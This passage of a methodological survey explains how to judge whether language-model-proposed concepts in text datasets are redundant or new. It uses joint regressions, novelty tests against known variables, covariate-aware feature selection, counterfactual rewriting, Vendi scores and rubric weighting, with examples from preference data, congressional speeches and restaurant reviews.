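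Repeated annotation can also reduce the error itself. If the annotator judges each text five times with independent errors and the researcher averages the answers, *s* falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Adding the twin raises the explained share of *T* from 0.95 to 0.98, a gain of about 0.02 instead of 0.09. Both twins could still be significant in a large enough sample, but the gain would be easier to dismiss. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the annotator makes every time.

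### Which concept enters first

A researcher can instead add the concepts one at a time and record how much each increases *R*², but the results then depend on the order. Whichever of A and B enters first gets an *R*² of 0.086, and the other adds 0.007. Ranking concepts by these gains would make one look like a major finding and the other nearly useless, although the data hardly distinguish them.

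Some proposers build this dependence into their lists. NLParam, which Movva and colleagues compared with HypotheSAEs, keeps a new concept only if its annotations improve the fit to the whole dataset. This removes exact copies but not necessarily paraphrases, since a noisy paraphrase usually improves the fit a little. It can also keep a vague concept and then reject a clearer version that comes later.

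Averaging a concept's gain over all possible orders gives A and B equal credit, about 0.047 each. This average is a fairer measure of importance but a worse measure of redundancy, because it makes A and B look like separate, moderately useful concepts. Reporting each concept's gain when it enters first and when it enters last is more informative for detecting redundancy. A large drop between the two means that other concepts on the list provide most of the same information.

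### Distinct concepts that predict nothing

A concept can also have a coefficient near zero because it is unrelated to the target. In the Community Alignment data, WIMHF found one feature for emphasising outdoor activities and one for focusing on emotions and psychological well-being. These features are not duplicates, but a one-standard-deviation increase in either changed the odds of winning by only about 2%, compared with 31% for writing in paragraphs instead of lists.

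An average near zero is unlikely to come from strong opposing preferences cancelling out here, because Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varied between people, and these two were among the least variable. The outdoor feature still describes a real difference between the answers, so a researcher studying how chatbots' answers vary should keep it, though one studying what people prefer can drop it. Failing the regression test is therefore not evidence that a concept repeats another.

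A concept that predicts little alone can also become significant in a joint regression. In NLParam's list for the restaurant reviews, "comments on portion size" made a difference of only 0.02 stars and explained almost none of the variation alone, but it was significant in the joint regression, which also contained "describes generosity in portion sizes". Once the model accounts for generous portions, many of the remaining comments about size are presumably complaints. The broad concept becomes useful only because its subtype is on the list, and it then measures something like "complains about small portions", which neither description mentions.

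### Sexual content and refusals on LMArena

The joint regression is often most useful for checking a specific suspicion about two concepts, such as whether LMArena voters' dislike of answers that avoid sexual descriptions merely reflects their dislike of refusals.

The effect persisted when Movva and colleagues held the refusal feature constant, but that alone would not be convincing, because the feature measures refusals imperfectly. Some of the effect of refusals could remain after the control, just as some of the effect of heat remained in the ice-cream example.

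As a second check, they had a language model find every pair in which either answer explicitly refused, and removed those pairs, which made up 8.8% of the data. The effect didn't change. If explicit refusals had been responsible, removing them should have made the effect much smaller, even if the model had missed a few. But the refusal feature occurred in 16% of the pairs, so some partial or evasive refusals may have stayed in the data. The team rightly concludes only that a dislike of refusals is not the sole reason people on LMArena favour the more sexual or toxic answer.

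## Novelty against what was already known

The LMArena check on sexual content and refusals tested whether one concept added anything to another. The same kind of regression can test whether a whole list of concepts adds anything to earlier knowledge, if someone can express that knowledge as variables. These might include the length of an answer, the speaker's state, how often a speech contains a certain phrase, or an annotator's judgments of a hypothesis from an earlier paper.

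The procedure has four steps.

1. Compute or annotate the known variables on held-out texts.
2. Fit a regression of the target on the known variables alone and record its AUC or *R*².
3. Add the new concepts and fit the regression again.
4. Report the gain, and the number of new concepts that are still significant.

The measured novelty of a list of concepts depends heavily on which variables count as known. Almost any list will look new if those variables predict the target poorly, and even a good list will appear to add little if they include a near-copy of the target.

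### Published phrases and earlier hypotheses

Movva and colleagues ran this test on two of the datasets they used for HypotheSAEs.

| Dataset | Known variables | AUC, known only | New concepts | AUC with both | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional speeches | Counts of 300 phrases | 0.61 | 33 | 0.74 | 28 |
| Headlines | 5 earlier hypotheses | 0.59 | 15 | 0.70 | 15 |

The phrases are sequences of two or three words (n-grams). Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy had published 150 that mark Republican speakers and 150 that mark Democrats. Batista and Ross had produced the headline hypotheses by using a language model on the same data to find new insights for marketing researchers. In both cases the new concepts more than doubled the improvement over guessing.

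Neither test used the strongest baseline that earlier knowledge could provide. A speech can be partisan without containing any of the 300 phrases, and a classifier trained on every word of the 114,000 training speeches would have been harder to beat. The headline test compared 15 new concepts with only five old ones. Several other studies had analysed the same headlines with word lists, and one found that negative words increase engagement and positive words reduce it. Movva and colleagues discuss these findings but did not include counts of these words in the regression, although counting them would have been easy.

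The counts in the last column also include only concepts that had already passed a significance test. Of the concepts HypotheSAEs proposed, 28 of 100 passed for the speeches and 15 of 20 for the headlines.

The gain of 0.11 doesn't show how much of the information in the old list the new one repeats, so it helps to run the test in reverse as well. The 20 headline concepts reach an AUC of 0.69 by themselves, which means the five earlier hypotheses can hardly have added more than 0.01. The new list therefore seems to contain most of the old list's predictive information, plus a good deal more.

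A concept can also stay significant because it measures an old idea better. "Oil companies" is one of the phrases that mark a speaker as a Democrat, and HypotheSAEs proposed the concept "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". Movva and colleagues reasonably prefer the concept because the phrase doesn't show whether the speaker is for or against the companies. But the concept could stay significant just because it picks up speeches that attack the industry without using that phrase.

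*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) describes a related method that replicated some earlier findings, added nuance to others and made some entirely new discoveries. A count of significant coefficients doesn't distinguish among these three, so someone still has to read the concepts with significant coefficients and sort them.

### Judges and mug shots

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) worked with photographs instead of texts, but they tried harder to account for what people already knew. They trained a neural network to predict from a mug shot alone whether a judge in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail the defendant before trial. Psychologists have studied reactions to faces for at least 100 years, so the network might only have rediscovered their findings.

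To check, the researchers collected each defendant's age, gender, race and skin colour, and had people rate the faces for dominance, trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. The raters were highly consistent, so measurement error is a smaller worry than with most annotated concepts. Together, all these features explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions.

*Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a lecture on such methods, gives the complement of that figure: known facial features leave about 78% of the predictive signal unexplained. The arithmetic is right, but the 78% is a share of the variation in the network's predictions, not in the judges' decisions. Some of that variation is probably the network's own error, which no facial feature could explain. The stronger evidence is that the network predicted the judges'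 decisions about as well with controls for the known features as without them.

No list of controls can cover everything people know about faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore showed people pairs of mug shots, matched on gender, race and age, and paid them for guessing correctly which defendant the judge had detained. The guesses summarise what people know even if they can't put it into words. The network remained highly predictive after they controlled for these guesses too.

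The team then altered faces to raise or lower the network's prediction and asked other people to describe what had changed. People first named how well-groomed the person looked. In the second round, the team kept grooming the same across the altered faces so that people would have to name something else, and they named heavy-facedness. Judges detained the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the gap for heavy-facedness was 7 points. Both features were also new to practitioners at a public defender's office and a legal aid society.

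According to Dell and Rambachan, the known features and the two new ones together explain 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. The two discoveries are new relative to the literature, to ordinary people's guesses and to practitioners, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

Dell and Rambachan also reanalysed 2,951 survey answers about the causes of inflation, which Andre and colleagues had coded by hand into 479 features. Ten structured variables predicted people's inflation expectations with a test *R*² of 0.108. Adding 20 concepts from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.147, and adding the hand-coded features instead raised it to 0.184. The gain from the concepts was 51% of the gain from the hand-coded features. This comparison doesn't show whether any of the concepts was new, because the concepts and the hand-coded features were in separate regressions.

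To look for new concepts, one study plotted each concept's correlation with expectations against its correlation with the closest hand-coded feature. Concepts about monetary policy and supply chains had close counterparts. Concepts about blaming Biden, particularly by a nickname, and about government "giveaways" predicted expectations but had no close counterparts. Plots like this can exaggerate the novelty of rare concepts, because base rates limit how high correlations can be.

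### Selecting concepts with covariates held fixed

If a list has room for only 20 concepts and known covariates explain half of them, a test at the end will remove that half without replacing it. Xu and colleagues instead account for the covariates when selecting SAE features, before a language model describes any of them.

Their example of national parks and party shows why this matters. Suppose a western and an eastern state each contribute 1,000 speeches, and Republicans give 700 of the western ones and 400 of the eastern ones. In the west 30% of each party's speeches mention national parks, and in the east 5% do, so the parties don't differ within either state. But in the combined data, Republicans gave 66% of the speeches that mention parks and 53% of the rest. An ordinary selection method could easily pick the parks feature.

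One of their two methods subtracts group averages. If *g* is the group a text belongs to, here the state, the method replaces each feature *z* and the target *y* with

*z* − (mean of *z* in *g*) and *y* − (mean of *y* in *g*).

In the example, the parks feature then has no association with party. The method also gives more weight to texts from small groups and selects features with a lasso, the same penalised regression that HypotheSAEs uses.

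Subtracting averages doesn't help when a difference reverses from one group to another, because the two directions still cancel. The other method, interaction-lasso, adds a copy of every feature multiplied by the covariate. A feature can then have, for example, a positive coefficient before 2011 and a negative one afterwards.

Xu and colleagues tested both methods on the bill summaries, where they had planted known differences between two sets of bills. The first test was to recover three differences in social policy, with three others in government and economics present as distractors. The covariates marked the social-policy topics but not the subtopics that differed. The second test used differences that reversed in 2011. The table gives the average F1 over ten runs. The last column is for a language model that saw examples from both sides of each true difference.

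| Test | Ordinary lasso | Averages subtracted, reweighted | Interaction-lasso | True differences shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social policy equally common in both sets | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Social policy scarce in one set | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Differences reverse in 2011 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Each method helped only with the problem it was meant for. Interaction-lasso can in principle handle both problems, but it has to choose from many more columns, and most entries in the added columns are zero because both the feature and the covariate are usually absent. A language model did much worse when it was given the texts labelled with their covariates and asked for differences, with an F1 of 0.08 when social policy was scarce.

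There is less evidence from real data. The team compared ordinary lasso with the covariate-aware method, which subtracts averages, on congressional speeches, with policy versus procedural talk as the covariate, and on transcripts of maths lessons, with behaviour management as the covariate. Experts rated the concepts found by only one method from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Those from the covariate-aware method averaged 3.10 and those from ordinary lasso 2.50. These averages are consistent with only five concepts per method, each rated by two people. One of the rated concepts was "extended discussions of units of weight", which may be new relative to behaviour management but is hardly a finding about good teaching.

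The method also can't adjust for a covariate that the researcher didn't specify. If they leave out the speaker's state, national parks will reappear on the list.

### Controlling for length

In preference data the usual known variable is length, which WIMHF measures as the difference in word count between the two responses. Movva and colleagues report that without controlling for length, "length-like" features emerge as apparent preferences. In the running example, "gives a short answer" (E) is little more than a rough word count, so it should add almost nothing once length is controlled for. "Refuses the request" (A) should keep any part of its effect that doesn't come from a dislike of short responses.

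A program can count words exactly, so length doesn't have the annotator errors that weaken most controls. But WIMHF controls for length with a single linear term. If people prefer 300 words to 100 but don't care whether an answer has 700 or 900, a straight line fits poorly, and a concept that correlates with length could remain significant despite the control.

Controlling for length can also remove too much. Specific details usually take more words, so part of any preference for them may look like a preference for length. The coefficient for details then describes only choices between answers of equal length. Someone who wants to know whether adding details would help an answer also needs the result without the control.

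### Concepts that restate the target

A large gain in prediction doesn't make a concept new. For example, HypoGeniC predicted slightly better than HypotheSAEs on restaurant reviews, but with concepts that restated the rating.

The extreme case would be the concept "gives the restaurant a low rating", which would predict the star rating almost perfectly. It would also pass the regression test against nearly any set of known variables, because researchers don't normally include the target among them. A test of added prediction therefore favours restatements of the target unless someone removes them first.

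One way to find them is to give a person or a language model only the name of the target and ask for concepts that would predict it. For star ratings, either would immediately suggest "expresses disappointment" but might not suggest "mentions dishonest business practices". This check would also flag some specific concepts that are easy to guess, such as rude staff, so a researcher still has to judge whether each flagged concept gives a reason for the rating or only repeats it.

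### When a generic concept hides specific causes

Adding the restatements to the known variables can hide real findings. Suppose 300 of 1,000 reviews express overall dissatisfaction, and 40 of those mention food poisoning. Dissatisfied customers give 1.5 stars on average, whatever the reason, and everyone else gives 4.5. Reviews that mention food poisoning average 1.5 stars and the rest average 3.7, a difference of about 2.2 stars. But when the regression includes overall dissatisfaction, the coefficient for food poisoning is exactly zero.

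That zero is correct for prediction, because once a researcher knows that a customer was dissatisfied, food poisoning adds nothing to the estimate of the rating. But food poisoning is the reason those 40 customers were dissatisfied, and the owner can do something about it. Rude staff and dishonest billing would also get a zero, even if the three causes together accounted for every unhappy review. Statisticians call a variable like dissatisfaction a mediator, because the causes affect the rating through it.

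With real annotations, the specific causes may remain significant, but their coefficients mean something different. In HypotheSAEs's list, rude or aggressive staff remained significant alongside a general complaint about service. The coefficient on rudeness describes roughly how much worse rudeness is than other complaints about service, not how much it hurts a restaurant overall.

The generic concept, overall dissatisfaction, works better as a second target. Regressing it on the specific concepts shows which complaints go with it, without controlling for a result they share. The known variables can then include only things that don't depend on the customer's reaction, such as the type of restaurant or the year.

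Controlling for people's guesses, as the mug-shot study did, could cause the same problem in another setting. It was safe in that study because people guessed only modestly better than chance. Someone who reads a restaurant review can usually guess its star rating quite closely, so controlling for the guess would remove nearly every concept in the review, including any that nobody had thought of.

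### Novelty as surprise

These regressions don't show whether a finding is obvious. HypotheSAEs found that Republicans discuss illegal immigration and Democrats criticise tax breaks for the wealthy, which anyone who follows American politics could have predicted. Such concepts can still add a lot of predictive power to a list of 300 phrases.

Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, measure novelty by comparing an observed correlation with the one a language model expects. They give GPT-4o a description of two variables and ask for the correlation between them. The probabilities that the model assigns to the digits of its answer yield a probability for each possible value. The researchers smooth these into a continuous curve *f* by replacing each value with a bell curve of standard deviation 0.4, a width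 they chose using 300 other correlations. The surprise of an observed correlation *r* is then

−log *f*(*r*).

Suppose the model assigns all its probability to a correlation of 0.7 between temperature and ice cream sales, and the correlation in the data is 0.8. The surprise is −0.22 (it can be negative because *f* is a density, which can exceed 1). If the model predicts 0.5 between household income and house prices but the data show −0.2, the surprise is 1.42. Ranking by the size of the correlation would put ice cream first. Gong and Castro Fernandez found that strong correlations are often well known or redundant. In a collection of city data, their method lowered the rank of the link between library visitors and book circulation and highlighted one between bike docks and community wealth.

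The researchers tested the model's expectations on 2,096 pairs of variables from real datasets. The expected correlation had the right sign for 78.8% of pairs and was off by 0.26 on average. The model's 95% intervals contained 89.2% of the observed correlations. About 11% fell outside, roughly twice the expected 5%, so some correlations would look surprising only because the intervals were too narrow. When the researchers instead asked the model to state a mean and a standard deviation directly, the resulting intervals contained only 49.1% of the observed correlations.

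Surprise and added prediction can disagree. The tax-break concept may add prediction but is unsurprising. A zero correlation is surprising when everyone expected a strong one, but it has no predictive value. Surprise scores also don't measure redundancy within a list, because the method scores each concept separately. "Refuses the request" and "declines to help" would get nearly the same score, and both could rank at the top.

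The two measures also use different bodies of knowledge. In a regression, a reader can inspect the list of known variables and object to it. A language model's knowledge is broader, but nobody can list it, and it changes when the researcher switches models. Gong and Castro Fernandez report that the model also predicts correlations that were not in its training data. A finding can therefore have low surprise because it was predictable, even if nobody had published it, and a published finding that the model never learned could still look surprising.

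The method would need some adjustment for proposed concepts, whose correlations with a target are often weak. Many of the headline concepts probably correlate with clicks at around 0.1. If the model predicts 0.1 and the data give −0.1, the sign is wrong, but the surprise is only 0.13 higher than for an exactly correct prediction. The bell curves are so wide that the score barely changes, even though a headline writer would want to know about the reversal. It might work better to ask the model for an expected difference in clicks or win rate and give it the concept's base rate, but Gong and Castro Fernandez warn that any change of model, prompt or measure requires choosing the width again.

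## Deciding when the measures disagree, and counting distinct concepts

Two concepts can look like duplicates on one measure and distinct on another, and the pattern of disagreement usually shows how the two concepts are related. The table shows all three measures for the running example. People again choose 20% of refusals and 60% of other responses.

| Pair | Phi | Descriptions | Gain in *R*² when the second joins A | Verdict |
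|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "refuses the request", and B, "declines to help" | 0.85 | Same meaning | 0.007, as much as annotating A twice would give | Merge |
| A and C, "refuses to give medical advice" | 0.41, the highest their base rates allow | C is a kind of A | 0 if people treat all refusals alike, 0.018 if they mind medical ones less | Keep C only if it predicts differently |
| A and D, "complies in full" | −0.94 | Near-opposites | About 0.003 | Treat as one axis, with D's sign reversed |
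| A and E, "gives a short answer" | 0.82 | Different meanings | Unclear from this dataset | Keep both |

D's small gain comes entirely from the 20 responses that neither refuse nor fully comply, and it depends on the assumption that people choose 40% of these. A researcher who cares about such responses would do better to replace D with a concept for them, such as "answers only part of the question".

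Testing whether C is redundant requires comparing the 40 medical refusals with the other 160. In the earlier example where people chose 50% of medical refusals and 12.5% of the others, the difference of 37.5 points is about 4.5 standard errors, so C should stay. But 40 medical refusals would usually be too few to detect a true difference of ten points. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that C is redundant, and collecting more medical refusals would help more than running another test on the same data.

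The table omits the case where two descriptions have the same meaning but a phi of only 0.5. If two annotations of one description also correlate at about 0.5, annotator error is enough to explain the low phi, and the researcher can merge the concepts.

### Texts that separate refusal from brevity

A and E are different ideas, so both belong on a list of what this chatbot does. Whether both belong on a list of what people dislike depends on how often people choose responses that have only one of them. If people dislike only refusals, we should expect them to choose about 20% of long refusals and 60% of short, helpful answers. If they dislike only short answers, those figures should be about 60% and 20%. If they dislike both, both figures should fall between 20% and 60%.

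The dataset has 20 responses labelled as long refusals and 40 labelled as short answers that don't refuse. If people chose 4 of the 20, a 95% interval for the win rate would run from 8% to 42%. That interval excludes 60% but is consistent with a moderate effect of length.

Annotator error is a bigger problem, because mistakes are concentrated in these small groups. The last calculation for A and B assumed that half of the 48 responses with only one of the two labels were refusals, which would give A 14 or 15 false positives. Most responses that don't refuse are long, so about 14 of the 20 "long refusals" might not be refusals. People would then choose about 48% of the group even if length had no effect, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that a longer refusal is much more acceptable. Reading all 60 responses by hand takes about an hour and removes most of this error.

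The second chatbot, which explains its refusals at length, gave 170 long refusals and 190 short answers that don't refuse. That is enough for a precise comparison if people have also voted on its answers. The comparison should use only this chatbot's answers, because the two chatbots may differ in other ways.

If no such data exist, the researcher can have a language model create the texts by lengthening short refusals without adding any help and shortening helpful answers without removing any. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of language models as judges, includes a suitable prompt for shortening, which tells the model to remove "redundancy and filler only" and to keep every fact, number, name and claim. People voted only on the original answers, so the rewrites need new votes. This is one reason much of the research on rewriting studies reward models, which score responses as a stand-in for human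 preferences and can score a rewrite almost for free.

### How cleanly rewriting changes one attribute

Rewriting a text to change one property is informative only if its other properties stay the same, and language models are not very good at that. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to change the reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity or length of a text. They measured all four with fixed formulas and treated each rewrite as a movement in four dimensions. They then divided the size of the movement perpendicular to the requested direction by the size of the whole movement. This ratio is 0 for a rewrite that changes only what was requested and 1 for one that changes only the wrong things. The median was 0.718 for Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama 3 models they tested. At that ratio, the unwanted movement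 is about as large as the movement in the requested direction.

The main test asked for three changes at once, which is harder than one. In a simpler test that tracked only difficulty and formality and asked for one change, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.147, but some of this apparent cleanness came from editing very little. It returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and its average error in the attribute it was supposed to change was nearly as large as the requested change.

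The side effects also follow the usual correlations. When Chang and colleagues asked for a harder text, the model also made it more formal, and it did worse when they asked for a text that was harder but less formal. Telling the model not to change anything else didn't fix this. Asking for a long refusal also goes against a correlation if most refusals in the model's training data are short. Newer models may well do better, but a researcher would have to check the rewrites to know.

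In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) cancel some side effects of rewriting instead of preventing them. GPT-4o almost always corrects typos when it rewrites a text, whatever the instruction, so comparing an original to its rewrite mixes the effect of the attribute being changed with the effect of better spelling. Reber and colleagues rewrite the text a second time to restore the attribute, then compare the two rewrites, both of which have corrected spelling.

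To test this, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. Comparing originals to single rewrites gave a false effect that grew with the number of typos, while comparing the two rewrites gave an effect near zero. On several real reward models, the apparent preference for longer answers was much smaller with this method than in a simple comparison of long and short answers.

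The side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions. That is plausible for typos but less so for refusals. A model that lengthens a refusal will probably add reasons, an apology or a suggestion of where else to look, and it will remove these when it shortens the refusal again. The two versions would then differ in helpfulness as well as length, and rewriting twice would not correct for this.

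Rewriting can also test a concept directly. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o propose reasons why a reward model preferred one response to another. They then added each proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Depending on the reward model, only 35% to 38% of the proposals changed both scores as expected. If each score had gone up or down at random, about 25% would have passed. A correct concept can still fail this test, because a clumsy rewrite can lower a score whatever it adds.

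Most of these methods therefore check the rewrites before using them. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) edits the gender markers in texts. A second model judges each rewrite, and one automatic check requires the length to stay between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. The same limit would be useful for turning a refusal into a helpful answer of similar length.

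Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, annotate every rewrite for all the concepts on their list. They accept a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did, and otherwise retry up to five times. This suits a researcher who already has an annotation matrix. Some changes to other concepts are unavoidable, since a refusal that becomes a full answer must gain D as well as lose A. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that because the same model writes and annotates the rewrites, it may miss its own mistakes.

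Strict checks can also skew the sample towards texts that were easy to change. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports the shares of rewrites that change the target, leave everything else alone, and do both, as well as how many survive the filter. Readers need that last figure to judge how selective the remaining sample is.

### Why pairwise verdicts do not give a count

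Even with a verdict for every pair, the number of distinct concepts may be unclear, because two concepts can each be close to a third without being close to each other. Suppose 160 responses in the running example have both B and E, which gives them a phi of 0.73. A researcher who ignores the descriptions and treats any pair with a phi above 0.8 as duplicates would merge A with B (0.85) and A with E (0.82), but not B with E.

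The usual filter goes through the list in order and drops any concept too similar to one it has already kept. In the order A, B, E, it keeps A and drops the other two, so the count is 1. In the order B, E, A, it keeps B and E and drops only A, so the count is 2. List order affected HARP's redundancy judge in the same way. With one broad concept and ten distinct subtypes, the count could be 1 or 10.

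Exact copies don't cause this problem, because two descriptions identical to a third must be identical to each other. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which has language models in several roles write criteria for grading answers, scans the criteria in order but removes only exact duplicates. The order doesn't affect how many criteria are left, but every paraphrase remains.

A researcher who wants to filter paraphrases can run the filter on the concepts in a few hundred random orders and report the range of counts. For the final list, it makes sense to sort the concepts by annotation reliability first, so that the filter keeps the better-measured version of each idea.

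### The effective number of concepts

The effective number of concepts does not depend on the cut-off or the order. Friedman and Dieng proposed it as a general measure of diversity in *The Vendi Score* (2022). The calculation has three steps.

1. Put the similarities between the *n* concepts in an *n* × *n* matrix, with 1s on the diagonal.
2. Divide the matrix by *n* and find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. With a correlation matrix, each eigenvalue is the share of the variation in the (standardised) columns that lies along one independent direction.
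3. Compute the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues:

effective number = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing.

The Vendi score of *n* concepts is 1 if they are all identical and *n* if they are all completely dissimilar. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a set with a score of *v* is as diverse as *v* completely dissimilar items.

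Take two identical concepts and one that is independent of both. The matrix is

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

and after division by 3 its eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The entropy is (2/3) × 0.405 + (1/3) × 1.099 = 0.637, and its exponential is 1.89.

The score is below 2 because one of the two ideas takes up two thirds of the list. Without the duplicate, it would be exactly 2. With nine copies of one concept and one of the other, it would be 1.38, even though the list still has two ideas. The score measures how evenly a list covers its ideas as well as how many it has. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of measures that give different weight to rare items. At one extreme, the measure counts the nonzero eigenvalues, which gives 2 for all three lists. With real annotations, though, hardly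 any eigenvalue is exactly zero, so that version would count nearly every concept as distinct.

For A, B and E, with correlations of 0.85, 0.82 and 0.73, the effective number is 1.61 regardless of order. On the second chatbot's responses, where refusals and short answers no longer coincide, it rises to about 2.25, assuming B correlates with E as weakly as A does. The count, like phi, therefore depends on the dataset.

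Annotator error also contributes to the effective number of 2.25 for two ideas. Two columns that correlate at 0.85 have an effective number of 1.31, even if they measure the same thing. At a reliability of 0.47, which GPT-4o-mini reached on the hardest song-lyric judgments, two copies of one concept would have an effective number of 1.78. A proposer whose concepts are vague and hard to annotate could therefore look more diverse than one with clear concepts. Annotating every concept twice and computing the effective number for each concept and its copy shows how much of the apparent diversity is noise.

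Embedding similarities cause the opposite error. If an embedding model gives every pair of unrelated descriptions a cosine of 0.3, twenty unrelated concepts score only 13.4. Scores are comparable only between lists of the same length, measured with the same embedding model.

When similarity is measured by signed correlations, the formula handles opposites correctly, because reversing a column's sign leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. A and D together score 1.14, close to 1, because they represent a single axis. A judge's verdicts may not work at all, because the formula requires a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and inconsistent verdicts can produce one. If a judge calls P and Q the same, and Q and R the same, but P and R distinct, one eigenvalue is negative and has no logarithm. Correcting correlations for annotator error can also produce negative eigenvalues.

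A high score also doesn't mean that the concepts are useful. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) combines the score with a rating of each item's quality. For proposed concepts, the rating could be annotation reliability or the accuracy of predictions on held-out texts.

### Share against total

Studies that compare methods for proposing concepts may report either the share of proposed concepts that are distinct or the number that are, and these two measures can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Suppose method X proposes 10 concepts, of which 8 are distinct, and method Y proposes 40, which are 20 ideas stated twice each. X has the higher share of distinct concepts (80% against 50%), but Y has more of them (20 against 8).

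The share is unfair to Y, because a long list gives each concept more chances to repeat another. Ecologists have the same difficulty when one survey catches more animals than another, and they solve it by drawing random samples of equal size. A random 10 of Y's 40 concepts would contain on average

20 × (1 − (30 × 29) / (40 × 39)) = 8.8

distinct ideas, where the fraction is the chance that both versions of an idea are left out. At equal length, Y is slightly better than X even on share.

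Users don't always see a random sample, however. If Y ranks its concepts and puts both versions of its best five ideas at the top, its first ten concepts contain only five ideas. Plotting the number of distinct ideas among the first 5, 10, 20 and 40 concepts shows this, and also shows when a longer list stops adding ideas. WIMHF faced the same trade-off between share and total in choosing how many features to train.

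### Dropping, merging or down-weighting

The simplest way to handle duplicates is to drop all but one, but this discards a second measurement of the same property. Merging keeps it. If A and B have independent errors and a reliability of 0.85 each, the average of their columns has a reliability of 2 × 0.85 / 1.85 = 0.92. The researcher keeps one description and uses the averaged column in the regression. D can join the average after its sign is reversed, although this blurs the 20 partial answers. Merging does not work for C, because every response with C also has A, so the responses with either concept are the same as those with A.

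The third remedy is to keep the duplicates but give each less weight. Researchers have studied this mainly for rubrics, which are lists of yes/no criteria that a language model uses to grade answers. If the grade is the sum of the scores on each criterion, a rubric with two versions of "is concise" counts brevity twice.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, work out how little a repeated criterion contributes. Suppose *m* criteria are equally informative about which answer is better, and the errors of any two correlate at ρ. Adding the criteria multiplies the signal by *m*, and so its square by *m*². It multiplies the variance of the error by *m* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ. The ratio of the two shows that *m* criteria are worth

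*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.85, two criteria are worth 1.08, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/0.85 = 1.18. This is lower than the effective number of 1.31 for the same correlation, because it measures the accuracy gained by adding the criteria up and not the variety among them.

Their method first has a language model remove criteria that largely overlap. It then weights the rest in proportion to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria and **1** is a column of ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, replacing equal weights with these raised agreement with the correct or preferred answer from 70.0% to 73.3% on JudgeBench and from 71.2% to 73.7% on a set of human preferences. The JudgeBench gain is only about 12 of 350 pairs, but the human preference set has roughly 10,200 pairs, and results were similar with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge.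 When the method searched longer for criteria, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights but hardly changed with the new weights.

All these versions had already dropped overlapping criteria, so the results show what down-weighting adds after dropping, not which works better alone. The weights also remove only part of the double counting. For two criteria that correlate at 0.85 and a third that is independent, all with equal variance, the formula gives weights of 0.74, 0.74 and 1, so the two correlated criteria together still have nearly one and a half times the weight of the independent one.

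*Many Voices, One Reward* gives two reasons not to merge similar criteria. A language model that merges them may introduce its own biases, and when several roles independently propose similar criteria, their agreement may indicate that the criterion is important. The risk of bias is a good reason to check merges by hand. The argument from agreement depends on how independent the roles are. If one model plays all of them, a repeated criterion may reflect only what that model tends to write. A researcher can merge duplicates and still keep a record of agreement by counting how many times each concept was proposed.

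## Eliciting distinct concepts by prompting a language model

Merging duplicates after annotation doesn't save the work of annotating them, so it would be better if the proposer produced fewer duplicates. The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Several studies compare prompting strategies, but most measure only how accurately the proposals predict a target. Accuracy doesn't measure how many proposals are distinct, because one very good concept can be enough to make a list predict well.

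These studies usually call the proposals hypotheses. A hypothesis typically pairs a concept with its expected effect, as in "reviews that mention a wedding are more likely to be truthful", so the same measures of redundancy apply.

### Sampling one prompt many times

The simplest way to get many proposals is to send one prompt many times. The answers vary because a language model chooses its words partly at random, but its favourite ideas keep coming back. If the proposer gives idea *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of distinct ideas in *K* answers is

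Σ (1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*K*).

Suppose a proposer can give ten reasons why people reject chatbot answers. It gives "refuses the request" half the time and divides the other half equally among the remaining nine. Eight proposals then contain 4.3 distinct reasons on average, and 32 proposals contain 8.6.

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, counted repeats in real samples. They gave GPT-4o-mini puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one list of whole numbers into another, for instance by replacing the list with its length. The model wrote each guess as a sentence and then as a short program. Two guesses counted as the same if their programs gave the same outputs for the same inputs, which is sameness of extension with a computer in place of the annotator. On puzzles that the model failed to solve, the averages were:

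| Answers sampled | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct rules | 1.40 | 1.79 | 2.92 | 4.56 | 7.89 |

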